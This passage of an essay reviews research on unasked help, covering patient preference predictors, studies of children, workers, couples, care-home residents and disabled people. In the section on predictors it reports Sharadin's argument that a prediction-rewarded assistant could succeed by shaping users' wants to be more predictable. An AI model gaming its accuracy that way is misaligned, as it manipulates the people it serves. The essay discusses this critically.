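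In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin doubts that a language model could predict a patient's medical preferences. Earp and colleagues argue that it should be able to, given good enough data, because language models are built to predict. Sharadin responds that climate models are also built to predict, yet nobody expects them to predict what a patient wants. He adds that a language model's answer can change with the politeness or punctuation of the question, which would be alarming if the answer decided whether a patient lived.

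Earp and colleagues reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that researchers can test different wordings, that framing sways human surrogates too, and that only experiments will settle how predictors and surrogates compare. This seems right, and the results so far suggest that the climate-model comparison is too pessimistic. But the 2024 paper makes surrogates look too easy to beat when it describes their accuracy as hovering around chance. A predictor that is right 70% of the time is only two percentage points more accurate than surrogates who are right 68% of the time.

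Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for personalised patient preference predictors (P4s). If a patient wrote in her messages what she thought about being kept alive, her family should read them. Training a model on them would throw away useful context, such as whether she was joking and whom she was talking to. If she didn't write about it, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population, and the answer will still sound like her. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that finds what the patient actually said and shows it to the family with the date and source.

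The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which many small choices together reveal something about a person that no single quotation does. None of the 20 kidney judgements in the 2025 experiment stated the answer to the next question, yet a small network could usually predict it correctly from all 20 together. A search tool would have returned 20 judgements about other patients and left the family to work out what they implied. But the choices in that experiment existed only because researchers had asked for them, and it is much less clear that years of emails and shopping would allow equally accurate predictions.

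### A prediction in place of an answer

These tools are meant for patients who can't be asked, such as S, whose husband or parents would otherwise have to guess what she would want. The woman at the kerb can answer for herself, so predicting her wishes better than a stranger does isn't enough to make asking her unnecessary.

None of these researchers proposes that helpers stop asking people what they want when they can answer, and several would like to ask them sooner. Sharadin favours requiring people to write an advance directive, a record of the treatment they would want, before they can receive subsidised non-emergency care. Marchegiani calls advance directives the gold standard. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that the predictor could draft a directive for people to correct and approve while they still can. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference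 Predictor)* project now describes its version as a "patient co-pilot" that shows people how their values conflict and helps them think through a decision.

The tests also can't show that a predictor does better than asking. Researchers can't check a prediction about an unconscious patient, so they test predictors on people who can still say what they want, and count a prediction as right if it matches the person's answer. A predictor that always matched would remove the need to ask for information. But before skipping the question, a helper would need evidence that the predictor is nearly always right about the decision at hand, and accuracy of 70% or 80% is far from that.

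People also have preferences about how a decision is made. Earp and colleagues accept this objection and want their model to predict, for example, how much a patient would want her family involved. A patient may want her daughter to decide, even if a program would make fewer mistakes. Similarly, someone may want a helper to ask her even when the helper already knows what she will say. On a test that scores only the final choice, that helper would get a perfect score without asking.

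Helpers who correctly predict what someone wants can also leave that person worse off by acting on the prediction. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* contrasts substituted judgement with the "best interests" standard, under which the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient's overall well-being. A man who says he would rather die than depend on a feeding tube may be wrong about what that life would be like, and a perfectly accurate prediction of his choice would reflect the same mistake. He might give the same answer if asked, but a doctor who asks can also tell him what living with the tube involves, which gives him a chance to change his mind.

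Sharadin's moral objection applies better to everyday assistants than to the hospital case. He argues that a system rewarded for accurate predictions can succeed either by learning what people want or by making them want things that are easier to predict. A model can no longer influence S, because she is unconscious. But an assistant that reorders the same coffee for years without asking may become more accurate partly because its user has stopped considering anything else. Its accuracy would then be poor evidence that the user lost nothing by not being asked.

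## Experiments and diary studies of unasked help between people

A program can correctly guess its user's answers every time and still leave her worse off, so its effects on her need to be measured as well as its accuracy. Psychologists have studied the effects of unasked help between people on schoolchildren, office workers and couples. They have looked at how the help makes people feel, whether it changes what they will try or can do for themselves later, and how well the task goes.

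If ask-first norms only save face, unasked help should hurt people's feelings but do little other harm. A man whose colleague fixes his spreadsheet uninvited might briefly feel belittled, but he would have a working spreadsheet and be just as good at making the next one. If the norms also reflect knowledge about what is good for people, unasked help should also do some damage to his skills or the spreadsheet.

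### Children who hear that they need help

For *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, Sierksma and Brummelman (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 619 Dutch children aged 7 to 9. They preregistered each one, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

The children had to pick the missing piece of a pattern. After six of these puzzles, every child was told that they had got three right and three wrong, whatever their real score, and that the researcher would look at their answers and decide whether they needed help. An hourglass turned on the screen for 30 seconds, and then a message appeared saying that the researcher had decided to give the correct answer, a hint or no help. The choice was actually random. The hint for the seventh puzzle was that each shape should occur three times, so the child could look for one that didn't.

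Afterwards, the children rated statements such as "I am good at the block test" on a row of six smiley faces. In the second and third experiments, they also chose four more puzzles, each time picking either an easy one that would teach them little or a hard one on which they might make mistakes but would learn a lot. The table compares children who got help with children who got none.

| Measure | Given the answer | Given a hint |
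|---|---|---|
| Felt competence, 1 to 6 (all three experiments) | −0.32 | −0.29 |
| Liking for the task, 1 to 6 (all three) | −0.24 | −0.10, could be chance |
| Felt need for help, 1 to 6 (all three) | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| Hard puzzles chosen, out of 4 (second experiment) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Hard puzzles chosen, out of 4 (third experiment) | −0.78 | −0.73 |

The drop in felt competence is about a third of a standard deviation, and Sierksma and Brummelman call their effects modest. They didn't pool the results for hard puzzles. A simple average of the two experiments would be about 0.4 of a puzzle for children given the answer, but it would hide how much their results differ.

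Children who got a hint doubted their ability about as much as those who got the answer, though teachers and parents often prefer hints because they leave the child something to do. The clearest advantage of hints was that children minded them less. They rated receiving a hint 0.89 points higher than receiving the answer in the second experiment and 0.75 points higher in the third.

Some children also seem to have hidden the help. When the researchers asked the children what help they had received, 26% of those given the answer reported it incorrectly, compared with 12% of those given a hint and 5% of those given nothing. Of the 202 children who were given an answer and replied, 32 said they had received no help. Sierksma and Brummelman suspect the children were ashamed, though they didn't measure shame.

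That looks like concern for face, and the gentler form of help reduced it. But the hint didn't prevent the self-doubt, so tact may not be enough to protect a child's sense of competence.

The evidence on felt competence depends heavily on the first experiment, in which being given the answer lowered it by 0.59 points. In the third, the drop was 0.28 points and could be chance, and in the second there was essentially no drop. Sierksma and Brummelman ran the second over Zoom during the pandemic, and they suggest that the children were distracted, or wanted to look good because they could see themselves on camera. Both explanations are plausible, but they proposed them after seeing the results. They also hadn't originally planned to pool the three experiments.

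A bigger problem for judging ask-first norms is that the children in the "no help" group heard that a researcher had looked at their answers and decided they could manage. That is a compliment, and part of the gap may come from it making them feel better about themselves. The other children heard that an adult had judged they needed help, which may have done more harm than the hint itself. An adult who quietly gave them the same hint might have done less harm.

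### Giving up sooner

An adult who takes over may also make a child try less hard next time. Sierksma and Brummelman describe an experiment by Leonard and colleagues (2021) with American children aged 4 and 5. When an adult said the task was hard and offered to "just do it for you", the children persisted less on a later task.

Sierksma and Brummelman tested for the same effect by timing how long the older children in their study worked on an unsolvable puzzle. The children gave up after about a minute on average, and neither answers nor hints made a reliable difference. One explanation they consider is that children may expect a helper who is in the room to step in again. If so, the younger children may have stopped trying because someone else was likely to finish the job, without losing any confidence, though they would still get less practice.

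Allyson Mackey, who worked on the study with Leonard, gave parents a rule of thumb in an interview with LA School Report: "Do not step in until your child asks for help". When her own daughter is doing a puzzle or homework, Mackey often makes a show of being busy with a book or the dishes so that the girl keeps trying for longer before asking.

Mackey's rule is stricter than an ask-first norm and is meant to build persistence, which has little to do with face. A parent who asked "Shall I help?" every minute would follow the ask-first norm but defeat that purpose. If Mackey is right, some norms about helping are based on the knowledge that people, or at least children, need time to struggle, and asking protects that time only if the child is willing to say no.

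### Who is helping whom

Maryland Smith's *When Helping Hurts the Helpers and How to Avoid It* (2021) describes four studies of help at work by Dana Harari, Michael Parke and Jennifer Carson Marr. Two were experiments with an imaginary workplace, in a third workers recalled their own experiences, and the fourth was a field study of consultants at a multinational firm. In all four, employees found unasked help from higher-status colleagues more threatening, and thought less of the helper as a result. Help from peers could also be threatening, but help from a subordinate wasn't. People who felt threatened were less likely to accept the help, which hurts them if they need it.

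Brown and Levinson's formula predicts that helpers will take the most care with people who have power over them, but an offer of help is least likely to lower those people's confidence. Someone who thinks ask-first norms serve the powerful would expect this.

Marr advises helpers to present unasked help as part of an exchange, for example as a favour the other person has already earned or will repay. She says this seems to reduce the threat. Presenting help this way gives the recipient no more say over it, and the helper learns nothing new about what the recipient needs. So if the advice is effective, much of the threat from unasked help at work must come from what the help implies about the recipient, or from the debt it creates.

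Race can have a similar effect to rank. Schneider and colleagues (1996) studied Black American students who received unasked help from a White fellow student. According to Sierksma and Brummelman's summary, the students had lower self-esteem and a more depressed mood as a result. A Black student in that position can't easily tell whether the helper noticed a difficulty or assumed one. Asking first might not solve this, since a helper who says "Do you need a hand?" only to Black students is making the same assumption.

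Sierksma and Brummelman point out that adults and children give more help, especially ready-made answers, to members of groups stereotyped as less intelligent. In their own experiments, most effects didn't vary with ethnicity or family income, but only a minority of the children came from such groups.

### When unasked help is also worse help

In *The Benefits of Receiving Gratitude for Helpers* (2019), Lee, Bradburn and colleagues asked managers to record for 10 days the help they gave colleagues and how the recipients responded. Managers got less gratitude for unasked help than for requested help. The day after giving unasked help, they also felt less sociable and less engaged with their work.

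These are losses to the helper, so they give a manager a selfish reason to wait for a request. They are also weak evidence of how recipients fared, since people can be ungrateful for help that did them good.

Russell Johnson, one of the researchers, told NZ Herald about two follow-up surveys of roughly 500 North American employees. Employees who recalled helping without being asked said they had understood the problem less well than those who recalled answering a request. Those who recalled receiving help felt more threatened, and said the help had worked less well, when they hadn't asked for it.

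Unasked help may therefore both threaten the people who receive it and fit their problems poorly. Mill and Hayek would have predicted the poor fit, since a colleague who answers a request has at least heard the problem described. The poor fit also makes people's reactions harder to interpret. Some of those who felt threatened may have been annoyed at getting the wrong help, or those who felt insulted may have remembered the help as worse than it was.

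Zhan, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Feeling obliged or happy to be a good soldier*, ran an experiment in which 231 people read about imaginary situations, and a diary study in which 111 employees made 854 daily entries. Unasked help from coworkers made people happier, while requested help left them feeling that they owed something. Both feelings led people to do more for their organisation.

The studies may disagree partly because they capture different events. Someone asked to recall a single occasion of unasked help may think of one that bothered them, while a daily diary also records events like a coworker bringing an extra copy of the agenda. That coworker has noticed what you need and saved you from asking, which can be embarrassing. Zhan and colleagues' results show at least that unasked help doesn't always hurt people's feelings.

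### Teaching against taking over

The workplace studies by Harari, Parke and Marr count both offering and providing as unasked help. *The Right Support* (Baker, 2025) looked at offers in particular. In the first of its two studies, 1,163 American undergraduates imagined being a project manager who had a report due the next day and didn't know how to write parts of it. In some versions, the manager thought about asking a coworker for help, and in others the coworker offered. The coworker would either explain the difficult parts or write them for the manager.

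Whether the manager asked or the coworker offered did not reliably change the students' willingness to accept help or the autonomy they expected to feel. What the coworker would do mattered much more. On five-point scales, the students expected to feel 0.42 points less competent and 0.36 points less autonomous if the coworker would take over rather than explain, and they were less willing to accept. They were also less willing if the coworker mainly wanted to impress the boss.

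Baker then followed 99 full-time workers for five weeks. Each Monday they named their main task for the week, and on Thursday they reported any help with it. They described 124 offers of help and 154 requests of their own. They accepted 91% of the offers and 95% of the help they had asked for. Whether the help began with an offer or a request didn't reliably predict anything else in the study, including mood and progress at work.

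Offering help follows the ask-first norm, so these results suggest that people lose little when a colleague offers instead of waiting for a request. They don't show that the offer itself benefited them, because neither study included a coworker who started on the report without offering first. Baker also acknowledges that workers may have accepted some of the offers only because refusing a colleague is awkward.

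The difference between teaching and taking over was smaller in real offices than in the imaginary one. In weeks when coworkers took over more, workers felt slightly less autonomous but no less competent.

In *Teach Me Fishing or Give Me the Fish*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether the kind of help people get affects how well they do their jobs. They asked 350 employees in China how much their coworkers explained problems to them and how much they just handed over solutions. Two weeks later, the employees described what the help had made them think about, and their supervisors rated their performance.

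Employees who got more ready-made solutions thought more about how they looked to their colleagues, which went with slightly lower performance ratings. Those who got more explanations paid more attention to the work, which went with higher ratings. Both indirect links were very weak. On five-point scales, one extra point of ready-made solutions went with a rating 0.03 points lower by this route, and one extra point of explanations went with a rating 0.02 points higher. The overall correlation between ready-made solutions and performance was only 0.04. Tan and colleagues add that the causation could run the other way, since coworkers may hand solutions to people who are already struggling.

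Even so, their proposed mechanism makes the face account harder to dismiss. If worrying about how you look to others distracts you from your work, a helper who saves your face also helps you do your job. A loss of performance then wouldn't prove that something other than face was at stake, but saving face would protect people's performance as well as their feelings.

Ready-made solutions were associated with more of this worry even among employees who thought their coworkers genuinely wanted to help. Tan and colleagues suggest that an unflattering judgement is harder to dismiss when it comes from someone who means well.

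Taking over and solving someone's problem doesn't always harm them. Lee, Simon and colleagues (2023) found that being taught made both men and women feel more competent, while being handed the solution made only men feel more competent. But a study by Lin found that handing people solutions reduced their confidence.

The hint in the experiments on children was useful for only one puzzle, whereas a coworker who explains how to report a project's finances has also helped with next month's report. This difference may explain why hints did little better than answers for children, in apparent conflict with the studies of adults. None of these studies tested whether the people who had been taught could do the next job alone, which is the outcome most relevant to skill. The main evidence on that outcome comes from older people in care.

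The students in Baker's first study also cared much more about who would do the work than about who spoke first, which supports the view that control matters to people independently of courtesy.

### Support that nobody notices

The best evidence for the face view comes from help that the recipient doesn't know about. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) had couples keep daily diaries while one partner prepared for the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise. Each partner separately recorded the support they had given or received. If a husband wrote that he had supported his wife that day but she recorded none, the researchers counted his support as unnoticed.

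Many acts of support went unnoticed by the person taking the exam, and these helped them cope. Bolger and colleagues proposed that knowing about support causes distress, which can cancel its benefit. In a later review, *Visible and Invisible Social Support*, Zee and Bolger describe unnoticed support as help given so indirectly that the recipient doesn't see it as help. A husband might say he feels like a walk and come back with the shopping, instead of telling his wife that she looks too exhausted to go.

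This is a problem for the view that being asked is good in itself. The wife couldn't agree to help she didn't know about, and her husband didn't find out what she needed by asking her, yet she was better off. The face account explains this easily. She had no reason to feel incompetent or indebted, and she didn't have to thank him. Asking would have spoiled this, because even if she had refused his offer, she would have known that he thought she was struggling. In the ask-or-act inequality, the value of being asked, v, would be negative.

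In a later study, *The costs and benefits of practical and emotional support on adjustment*, Shrout, Herman and Bolger (2006) used diaries from 68 law graduates and their partners in the month before the New York bar exam. When partners reported giving practical support, the graduates were less tired and more energetic. When the graduates noticed emotional support, they were angrier, more anxious and more depressed. The harm may therefore come mainly from comforting, and much less from practical help such as cooking dinner.

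Distress itself may also explain part of the pattern. Someone who is falling apart the week before an exam will probably get comfort that she can't miss, and she will also feel terrible, so noticed support can go with low mood without causing it. In *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress*, Shrout, Bolger and colleagues looked more closely at the timing of these effects in a larger group of 312 graduates and their partners. But diary researchers can't randomly assign who gets comforted, so some doubt about cause remains.

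Maisel and Gable (2009) asked 67 couples who lived together to record the support they gave and received each day. Both noticed and unnoticed support was associated with less sadness and anxiety, but only when it was responsive to the recipient's needs. The husband who brings home the shopping doesn't help his wife if she needed the walk. The knowledge explanation therefore applies here too, because he has to find out what she needs. People who live together can often tell without asking, but a stranger or a new colleague usually can't.

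In *When Visibility Matters*, researchers recorded 61 couples while one partner talked about a personal goal, and independent raters judged how openly the other gave support. People who received more open emotional support tended to feel more supported. Feeling looked after is presumably part of what people want from a partner, and they can't get that feeling from help they never notice.

In *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment*, support that the recipient didn't notice had no overall link to depression or to a sense of purpose in life. However, women whose partners gave more of it had more symptoms of depression, while men showed no such link. Perhaps a woman who doesn't notice her partner's support concludes that he isn't giving any, which would be especially painful when they share the problem. Men may also have given more unnoticed support when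 their partners were already depressed.

The diary studies are fairly good evidence that asking can do some harm between people who know each other well. They don't justify ignoring a refusal, since nobody in them had refused the unnoticed help. They also measure mood and stress, which matter on any account of welfare but settle the question only for a hedonist. Unnoticed help is risky when the helper guesses wrong, because the recipient can't undo a mistake she hasn't noticed.

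### The missing comparison

Most of these studies compare unasked help with requested help or with no help. Few compare it with help given after the helper asks whether it is wanted. A worker who requests help has already decided that she needs it, and has chosen when to get it and from whom. If she does better than a worker who got unasked help, any of these differences could be the reason. Comparing unasked help with no help can't separate the effect of the help itself from the effect of not having been asked. Harari and Amir have compared offering help with providing it unasked, but their helper was an AI.

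An experiment with children could fill the gap fairly easily. Before the puzzles, the researchers would privately ask every child, among other questions, whether they like getting hints when they are stuck. They would then randomly assign only the children who said yes to either get a hint straight away or first be asked "Would you like a hint?" Since nearly all of these children want the hint, the helper would learn almost nothing useful from asking. Any difference in how the two groups felt, or in what they tried next, would directly measure v.

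The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that a hint lowers felt competence by 0.3 standard deviations, roughly as it did among the Dutch children, and that asking first would halve that drop, a difference of 0.15. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference requires about 16 divided by the square of that difference in each group. That is about 710 children per group, or 1,420 in total, more than twice as many as in all three Dutch experiments together.

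## Control and help in care homes

Care-home staff help the same people wash, dress and eat every day, often for years. This lets researchers look for slow effects that an hour with a schoolchild or a few weeks in an office would miss. The face account doesn't obviously predict such effects. But embarrassment could harm a resident's health by keeping him in his room, so an effect on health would count against the face account without refuting it.

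### Two floors of one nursing home

The psychologists Langer and Rodin describe the best-known experiment in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They worked with 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home, choosing floors with similar residents and deciding at random which floor got which treatment.

The home's administrator called a meeting of fourth-floor residents and told them that they were responsible for themselves. They could decide things such as how to arrange their furniture, and each had a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff took care of the residents' plants.

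Three weeks later, the fourth floor had improved more in alertness, active participation and general well-being. The happiness figures below come from the World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, which converts them to a scale from 0 to 10. They cover only 45 people, about half the residents. The death figures come from a follow-up 18 months after the experiment.

| | Told to decide for themselves | Told that staff would see to things |
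|---|---|---|
| Residents | 47 | 44 |
| Happiness before | 6.31 | 5.99 |
| Happiness three weeks after | 6.65 | 5.84 |
| Died within 18 months | 7 (15%) | 13 (30%) |

The changes in happiness on the two floors differ by about half a point, and the decline on the second floor accounts for almost a third of that difference. Without a third group, we can't tell how much choice helped the fourth-floor residents and how much the administrator's message harmed those on the second floor. The experiments on Dutch children had a similar problem.

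### The correction

At the 18-month follow-up, nurses' ratings and measures of health were still better on the fourth floor, but the deaths got most of the attention. Both floors had plants, yet people often retell the result as "looking after a plant halves mortality".

Rodin and Langer first reported a z-score of 3.14 for the difference in deaths, meaning it was 3.14 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 600 experiments. The next year they published a correction. The psychologist Green (2014) gives the new z-score as 1.74, which chance would produce about once in 12 experiments. Both this result and a more common test he ran on the raw numbers fell short of the usual threshold for significance. Rodin and Langer called for "a more cautious interpretation" of the deaths. According to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's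 LeadingAge conference?* (McKnight's), the study had 848 citations and the correction had six when the psychologist James Coyne checked.

Coyne thinks any effect on mortality was probably spurious. Hall says in *Hotels and houseplants* that there was no true effect, but the data don't rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points more deaths on the fourth floor to about 32 points fewer. The study is too small to tell us whether control over daily life affects how long people live.

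Assigning the treatments by floor is a problem for all the results, including happiness. Hall points out that one floor might have had fitter residents, more sunshine or more diligent staff. If one floor was going to do better anyway, there was a 50% chance that it would be the floor whose residents were told to decide for themselves. Studying more residents on each floor wouldn't have reduced that chance, because residents on the same floor would still have shared the same staff. Reducing it to 5% would have taken at least six floors, with three getting each treatment, since there are 20 ways to choose three floors from six. Comparing each floor with its own starting point helps, but can't rule out the possibility that a good nurse started work upstairs that month, for example.

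A later experiment in England had the same weakness. *In home or at home?* (Knight, Haslam and Haslam, 2010) followed people moving into a new care facility. On one floor, 27 residents helped decide on the décor, while those on another floor did not. Four months after the move, the residents who had helped decide still reported better well-being and used the communal space more, and staff thought they were happier and healthier.

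A second result in the same direction makes it less likely that the first came from a chance difference between floors. But these residents made their decisions together, so they may have benefited from getting to know each other. Langer and Rodin's treatment also combined choices with an encouraging talk and a plant to care for. In World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, the administrator of an Ohio home told one group to make their own decisions and gave them a bird feeder to monitor. Whole-home reforms combine even more changes. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* describes a drop in adverse health events after an institution adopted a more "resident-directed" routine, but the institution had also changed its physical layout.

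### Visits that people could count on

Schulz (1976) avoided the problem with floors by randomly assigning 40 individual residents of a retirement home to four groups. Students visited three of the groups over two months. Residents in the first group decided when the student came and for how long. Those in the second had visits on a matching schedule, which they knew in advance but couldn't change. Students dropped in unannounced on the third group, and the fourth had no visits.

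Residents who controlled the visits did better on measures of health, mood and activity than those who had unannounced visits or none. Residents who only knew when to expect visits also did better, and Schulz found no significant difference between them and the residents who had control. He had pointed out that people who control an event can usually predict it too, so an apparent benefit of control may come from predictability.

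If that's right, a carer could do much of the good by giving notice. "I'll come at ten to help you wash" lets a resident plan around the visit, though it doesn't ask her anything. But Schulz's experiment had only ten people in each group, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. Residents could easily benefit more from deciding for themselves than from merely knowing what to expect, and the experiment could have missed it.

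Schulz and Hanusa (1978) followed up with the same residents two to three and a half years after the visits ended. One measure was "zest for life", rated from 1 (completely hopeless) to 9 (extremely enthusiastic), according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Schulz & Hartman-Hanusa (1978)*. The residents who had controlled or predicted their visits had lost their gains and declined steeply, while the others had stayed more stable.

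Both groups that declined had lost a pleasant event they could count on. Losing the students' company can't fully explain the decline, because the residents with unannounced visits lost it too and did not decline. Losing control can't fully explain it either, because the residents who could only predict their visits never had any. Langer and Rodin's residents, by contrast, could go on arranging their rooms after the researchers left, which may be why the nurses still rated them more highly 18 months later. Both studies are small, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile them.

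Still, it's a reason not to give people control only temporarily. A home that consults residents for a three-month project and then returns to its old routine could leave them worse off than if it had never started. An AI helper that asked its user first for a year, then stopped because its guesses had become good enough, would also be taking control away. Its user would still have the help, though, whereas Schulz's residents lost the visits altogether.

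During the pandemic, many homes suddenly took control away from residents. *The impact of protective measures against COVID-19 on the wellbeing of residents* reviews interviews from the first lockdowns. Most residents interviewed in Israel understood the reasons for the restrictions but felt that losing control over their lives had harmed their well-being. They had also lost contact with their families, so we can't tell from the interviews how much of the harm came from losing control.

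### Help that leaves people less able

Avorn and Langer (1982) came closer to measuring the loss of skill that Mill's argument predicts. They randomly assigned 72 nursing-home residents to three groups and tested them on a simple puzzle. In practice sessions, one group got direct help and another got only encouragement, while the researchers left the third group alone. Afterwards, the helped residents did worse on the puzzle than at the start, and the encouraged residents did better.

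Missing out on practice shouldn't have made the helped residents worse at the puzzle than before. They may have concluded that they couldn't manage, or stopped trying because they expected someone to step in. The same two explanations came up for children who persisted less after an adult took over. Doing a puzzle is very different from getting dressed, but the help affected what residents could do, and politeness alone would not have prevented that.

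The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues found one way ordinary care could produce the same effect. They observed staff and residents during routines such as washing and dressing. Staff tended to help when residents acted dependently, for instance by waiting for someone to put on their socks, and mostly ignored them when they managed alone. Residents could therefore get company more reliably by acting helpless than by doing things for themselves.

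These findings count against taking over by default, but they don't clearly support asking first. If a carer asks, "Shall I do your socks?", a lonely resident will probably say yes, and she gets no more practice than if the carer had started without asking. The deference norm wouldn't protect her skills either if she is the one who calls for help. To protect them, the carer would have to sit with her and encourage her while she put the socks on herself. That may help her stay able to dress herself, but she is an adult and may reasonably prefer to save her energy for something else.

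### What the correlations can show

A much larger body of evidence comes from questionnaires. Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023) combined studies of this kind in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences*. Across 18 studies, residents' experience of autonomy correlated with their wellness at r = 0.33 (95% CI 0.27 to 0.39). Across eight studies, their experience of being controlled correlated with wellness at r = −0.16 (95% CI −0.27 to −0.06). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in wellness associated with each, about 11% for autonomy and under 3% for control.

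The link with autonomy was similar across countries, ages and kinds of wellness, but the link with control varied more. It didn't appear for physical well-being, and it was weaker in samples with more women, with a projected value of zero for a sample made up entirely of women.

A correlation can't show whether having more say makes residents happier. Staff may give more say to residents who are already healthy and cheerful, because they need less help and are easier to consult. A depressed resident may feel controlled by a carer her neighbour finds considerate. A well-staffed home may also offer both more choices and better food. Following people over time would help separate these explanations, but Bradshaw and colleagues found a lack of such studies.

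The questionnaires also measure more than whether someone gets to decide. The "autonomy" studies include measures of feeling capable and feeling close to others, which most people would count as part of doing well. The "control" studies include amotivation, or lack of drive, which is hard to tell apart from a symptom of depression. Amotivation and frustrated psychological needs had the clearest negative links with wellness, while acting from outside pressure or guilt had no reliable link. Some of the correlation may therefore come from measuring nearly the same thing twice.

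Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomised trials of programmes built around autonomy. One reported that its programme reduced residents' anxiety, and the other that its programme increased their physical activity. The programmes were too different for their results to be combined, but the trials are better evidence than the correlational findings are that supporting autonomy does some good.

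### Control without constant questions

Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that some control over daily life is good for care-home residents. They provide much less evidence about asking before each act of help, because none of them compared carers who asked every time with carers who didn't. A resident can have a good deal of control without being asked each time, for example if she has arranged to wash before breakfast and dress herself. And being asked "Ready for your bath?" every evening gives her very little control if she gets the bath whatever she says.

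This means that v in the ask-or-act inequality may depend more on the decision than on the question. v could be large the first time a carer asks a resident how she wants her mornings to go, but it may be close to zero by the fiftieth time, even though the question still takes as much of her attention.

The residents whose words Bradshaw and colleagues collected wanted a say in some things and were happy to leave others to staff. They wanted to make their own beds and decide what to eat. One researcher found that residents didn't mind someone else preparing and serving their food, because they had willingly given that up. One resident said, "of course I am dependent. And that is a feeling of safety". But one resident's rule for visitors was that "they shall knock on the door". Whether someone wants a visitor changes from hour to hour, so a standing arrangement can't replace asking each time.

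Care homes also complicate the claim that asking first spares helpers effort. A carer can often dress a resident faster than the resident can dress herself, so a rushed carer saves time by not asking. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that supporting autonomy would add to the demands on already stretched staff. Residents are also badly placed to insist on being asked. In one study, they felt they had to accept how staff treated them because they depended on the staff and were afraid of being "disliked or seen as whiners". This fits the prediction from Singh and colleagues' theory that helpers will tend to stop asking when recipients have little power to complain.

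The same fear makes standing arrangements risky. A resident who agreed in January to early baths may hate them by June and say nothing. Someone has to ask her again from time to time, preferably someone other than the carer she relies on for her baths.

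## Reports from disabled and chronically ill people

People grabbed by strangers in the street may report more frankly on the help than care-home residents do, because they will probably never see the helper again, while a resident has to go on living with the carer she complains about. Disabled people also get unasked help often enough to notice what keeps going wrong. A blind writer for the American Foundation for the Blind found that strangers in New York stopped interfering once the writer switched from a white cane to a guide dog. When the dog had a leg problem and the writer went back to the cane for about three months one summer, somebody shouted or grabbed at nearly every intersection. The writer was presumably no worse at crossing roads during those months, so most of these strangers were probably reacting to the cane rather than to any sign of difficulty.

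### Two views of a seized arm

In *Disability Stereotypes and Biases*, the psychologist Katie Wang describes two experiments, published in 2015, on how people judge this kind of help. She recruited 102 blind people through the email lists of blindness organisations and 166 sighted people online for the first experiment. Both groups read about Mary, a blind 22-year-old who travels alone with a white cane and stops to ask a pedestrian for directions. In one version, the pedestrian grabs her arm without her consent and insists on taking her to her destination. In the other, the pedestrian ignores the question and tells her to go home.

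In *Consequences for disabled people who confront patronizing help* (Stueven, 2021), blind participants rated both the arm-grabbing and the hostile reply as highly inappropriate, while sighted participants rated only the reply that way and considered the arm-grabbing relatively appropriate. This disagreement accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings, after setting aside the overall differences between the two groups and between the two versions. Chance alone would produce a disagreement this large less than once in 1,000 experiments.

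Mary had asked for help, and the pedestrian took her where she wanted to go, so blind participants were objecting to how the pedestrian helped. Many sighted people saw little wrong with it. Members of blindness organisations may mind more than other blind people do. Even so, a sighted helper's sense of what is appropriate seems to be a poor guide to how the help will feel to a blind person.

### The penalty for refusing

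In the second experiment, 249 people read the same story with one of two endings. Mary either went along with the pedestrian or said that she could handle herself "just fine" and had only wanted simple directions. When she objected, participants rated her about 1.5 points less warm on a seven-point scale if the pedestrian had grabbed her than if the pedestrian had been hostile. They also rated the grabbing almost 2 points more appropriate than the hostility. This difference statistically explains a little over 0.6 of the 1.5 points, apparently because the same objection seems ruder to people who think the stranger was being kind.

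Later experiments in *Consequences of Confronting Patronizing Help for People with Disabilities* (2019) compared ratings of disabled people before and after they objected. In the first, 137 participants rated blind people as ruder and less warm afterwards, whether the blind person was a man or a woman. In the second, 368 participants read about a pedestrian grabbing someone and trying to steer them across a street. Participants rated both blind people and wheelchair users as less warm after they objected, but the drop was larger for blind people. Anyone who answers a stranger sharply might seem less warm, but both groups responded in the same way, so this can't explain the difference between them.

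Refusing doesn't always make a bad impression. In *HELP THAT HURTS* (Thompson and Strickland-Hughes, 2024), 421 adults read about an older woman, with or without a cane, who either reluctantly accepted unnecessary help or politely objected to it. They thought she was warmer and more competent when she objected. A milder reply may be safer, or people may judge an older woman differently from a young blind one. People who are deciding whether to shake off a stranger's hand can't be sure how it will look.

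If people expect to suffer for refusing help, their acceptance is weak evidence that they wanted it. Suppose that half of a helper's offers are unwelcome, and that people accept all the welcome ones and 60% of the unwelcome ones to avoid a scene. Out of 100 offers, people accept 80, but only 50 of those were welcome. If the helper counts every acceptance as a success, he will conclude from his 80% success rate that he is good at judging who needs his help.

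A story in the National Federation of the Blind's *Don't Throw The Nickel* shows how such an acceptance can happen. A bellman carried the blind author's bag to his hotel room and then refused a tip, explaining that he was a Christian. The author thanked him and didn't argue, partly because he didn't think it would help. The bellman couldn't tell that the man he had treated as a charity case would rather have paid.

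People who refuse help may be thinking of other disabled people as well as their own reputation. In *Encounters of help*, Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova (2025) interviewed a man with severe sight loss who takes care over how he declines, so that the stranger will still offer help to the next visually impaired person.

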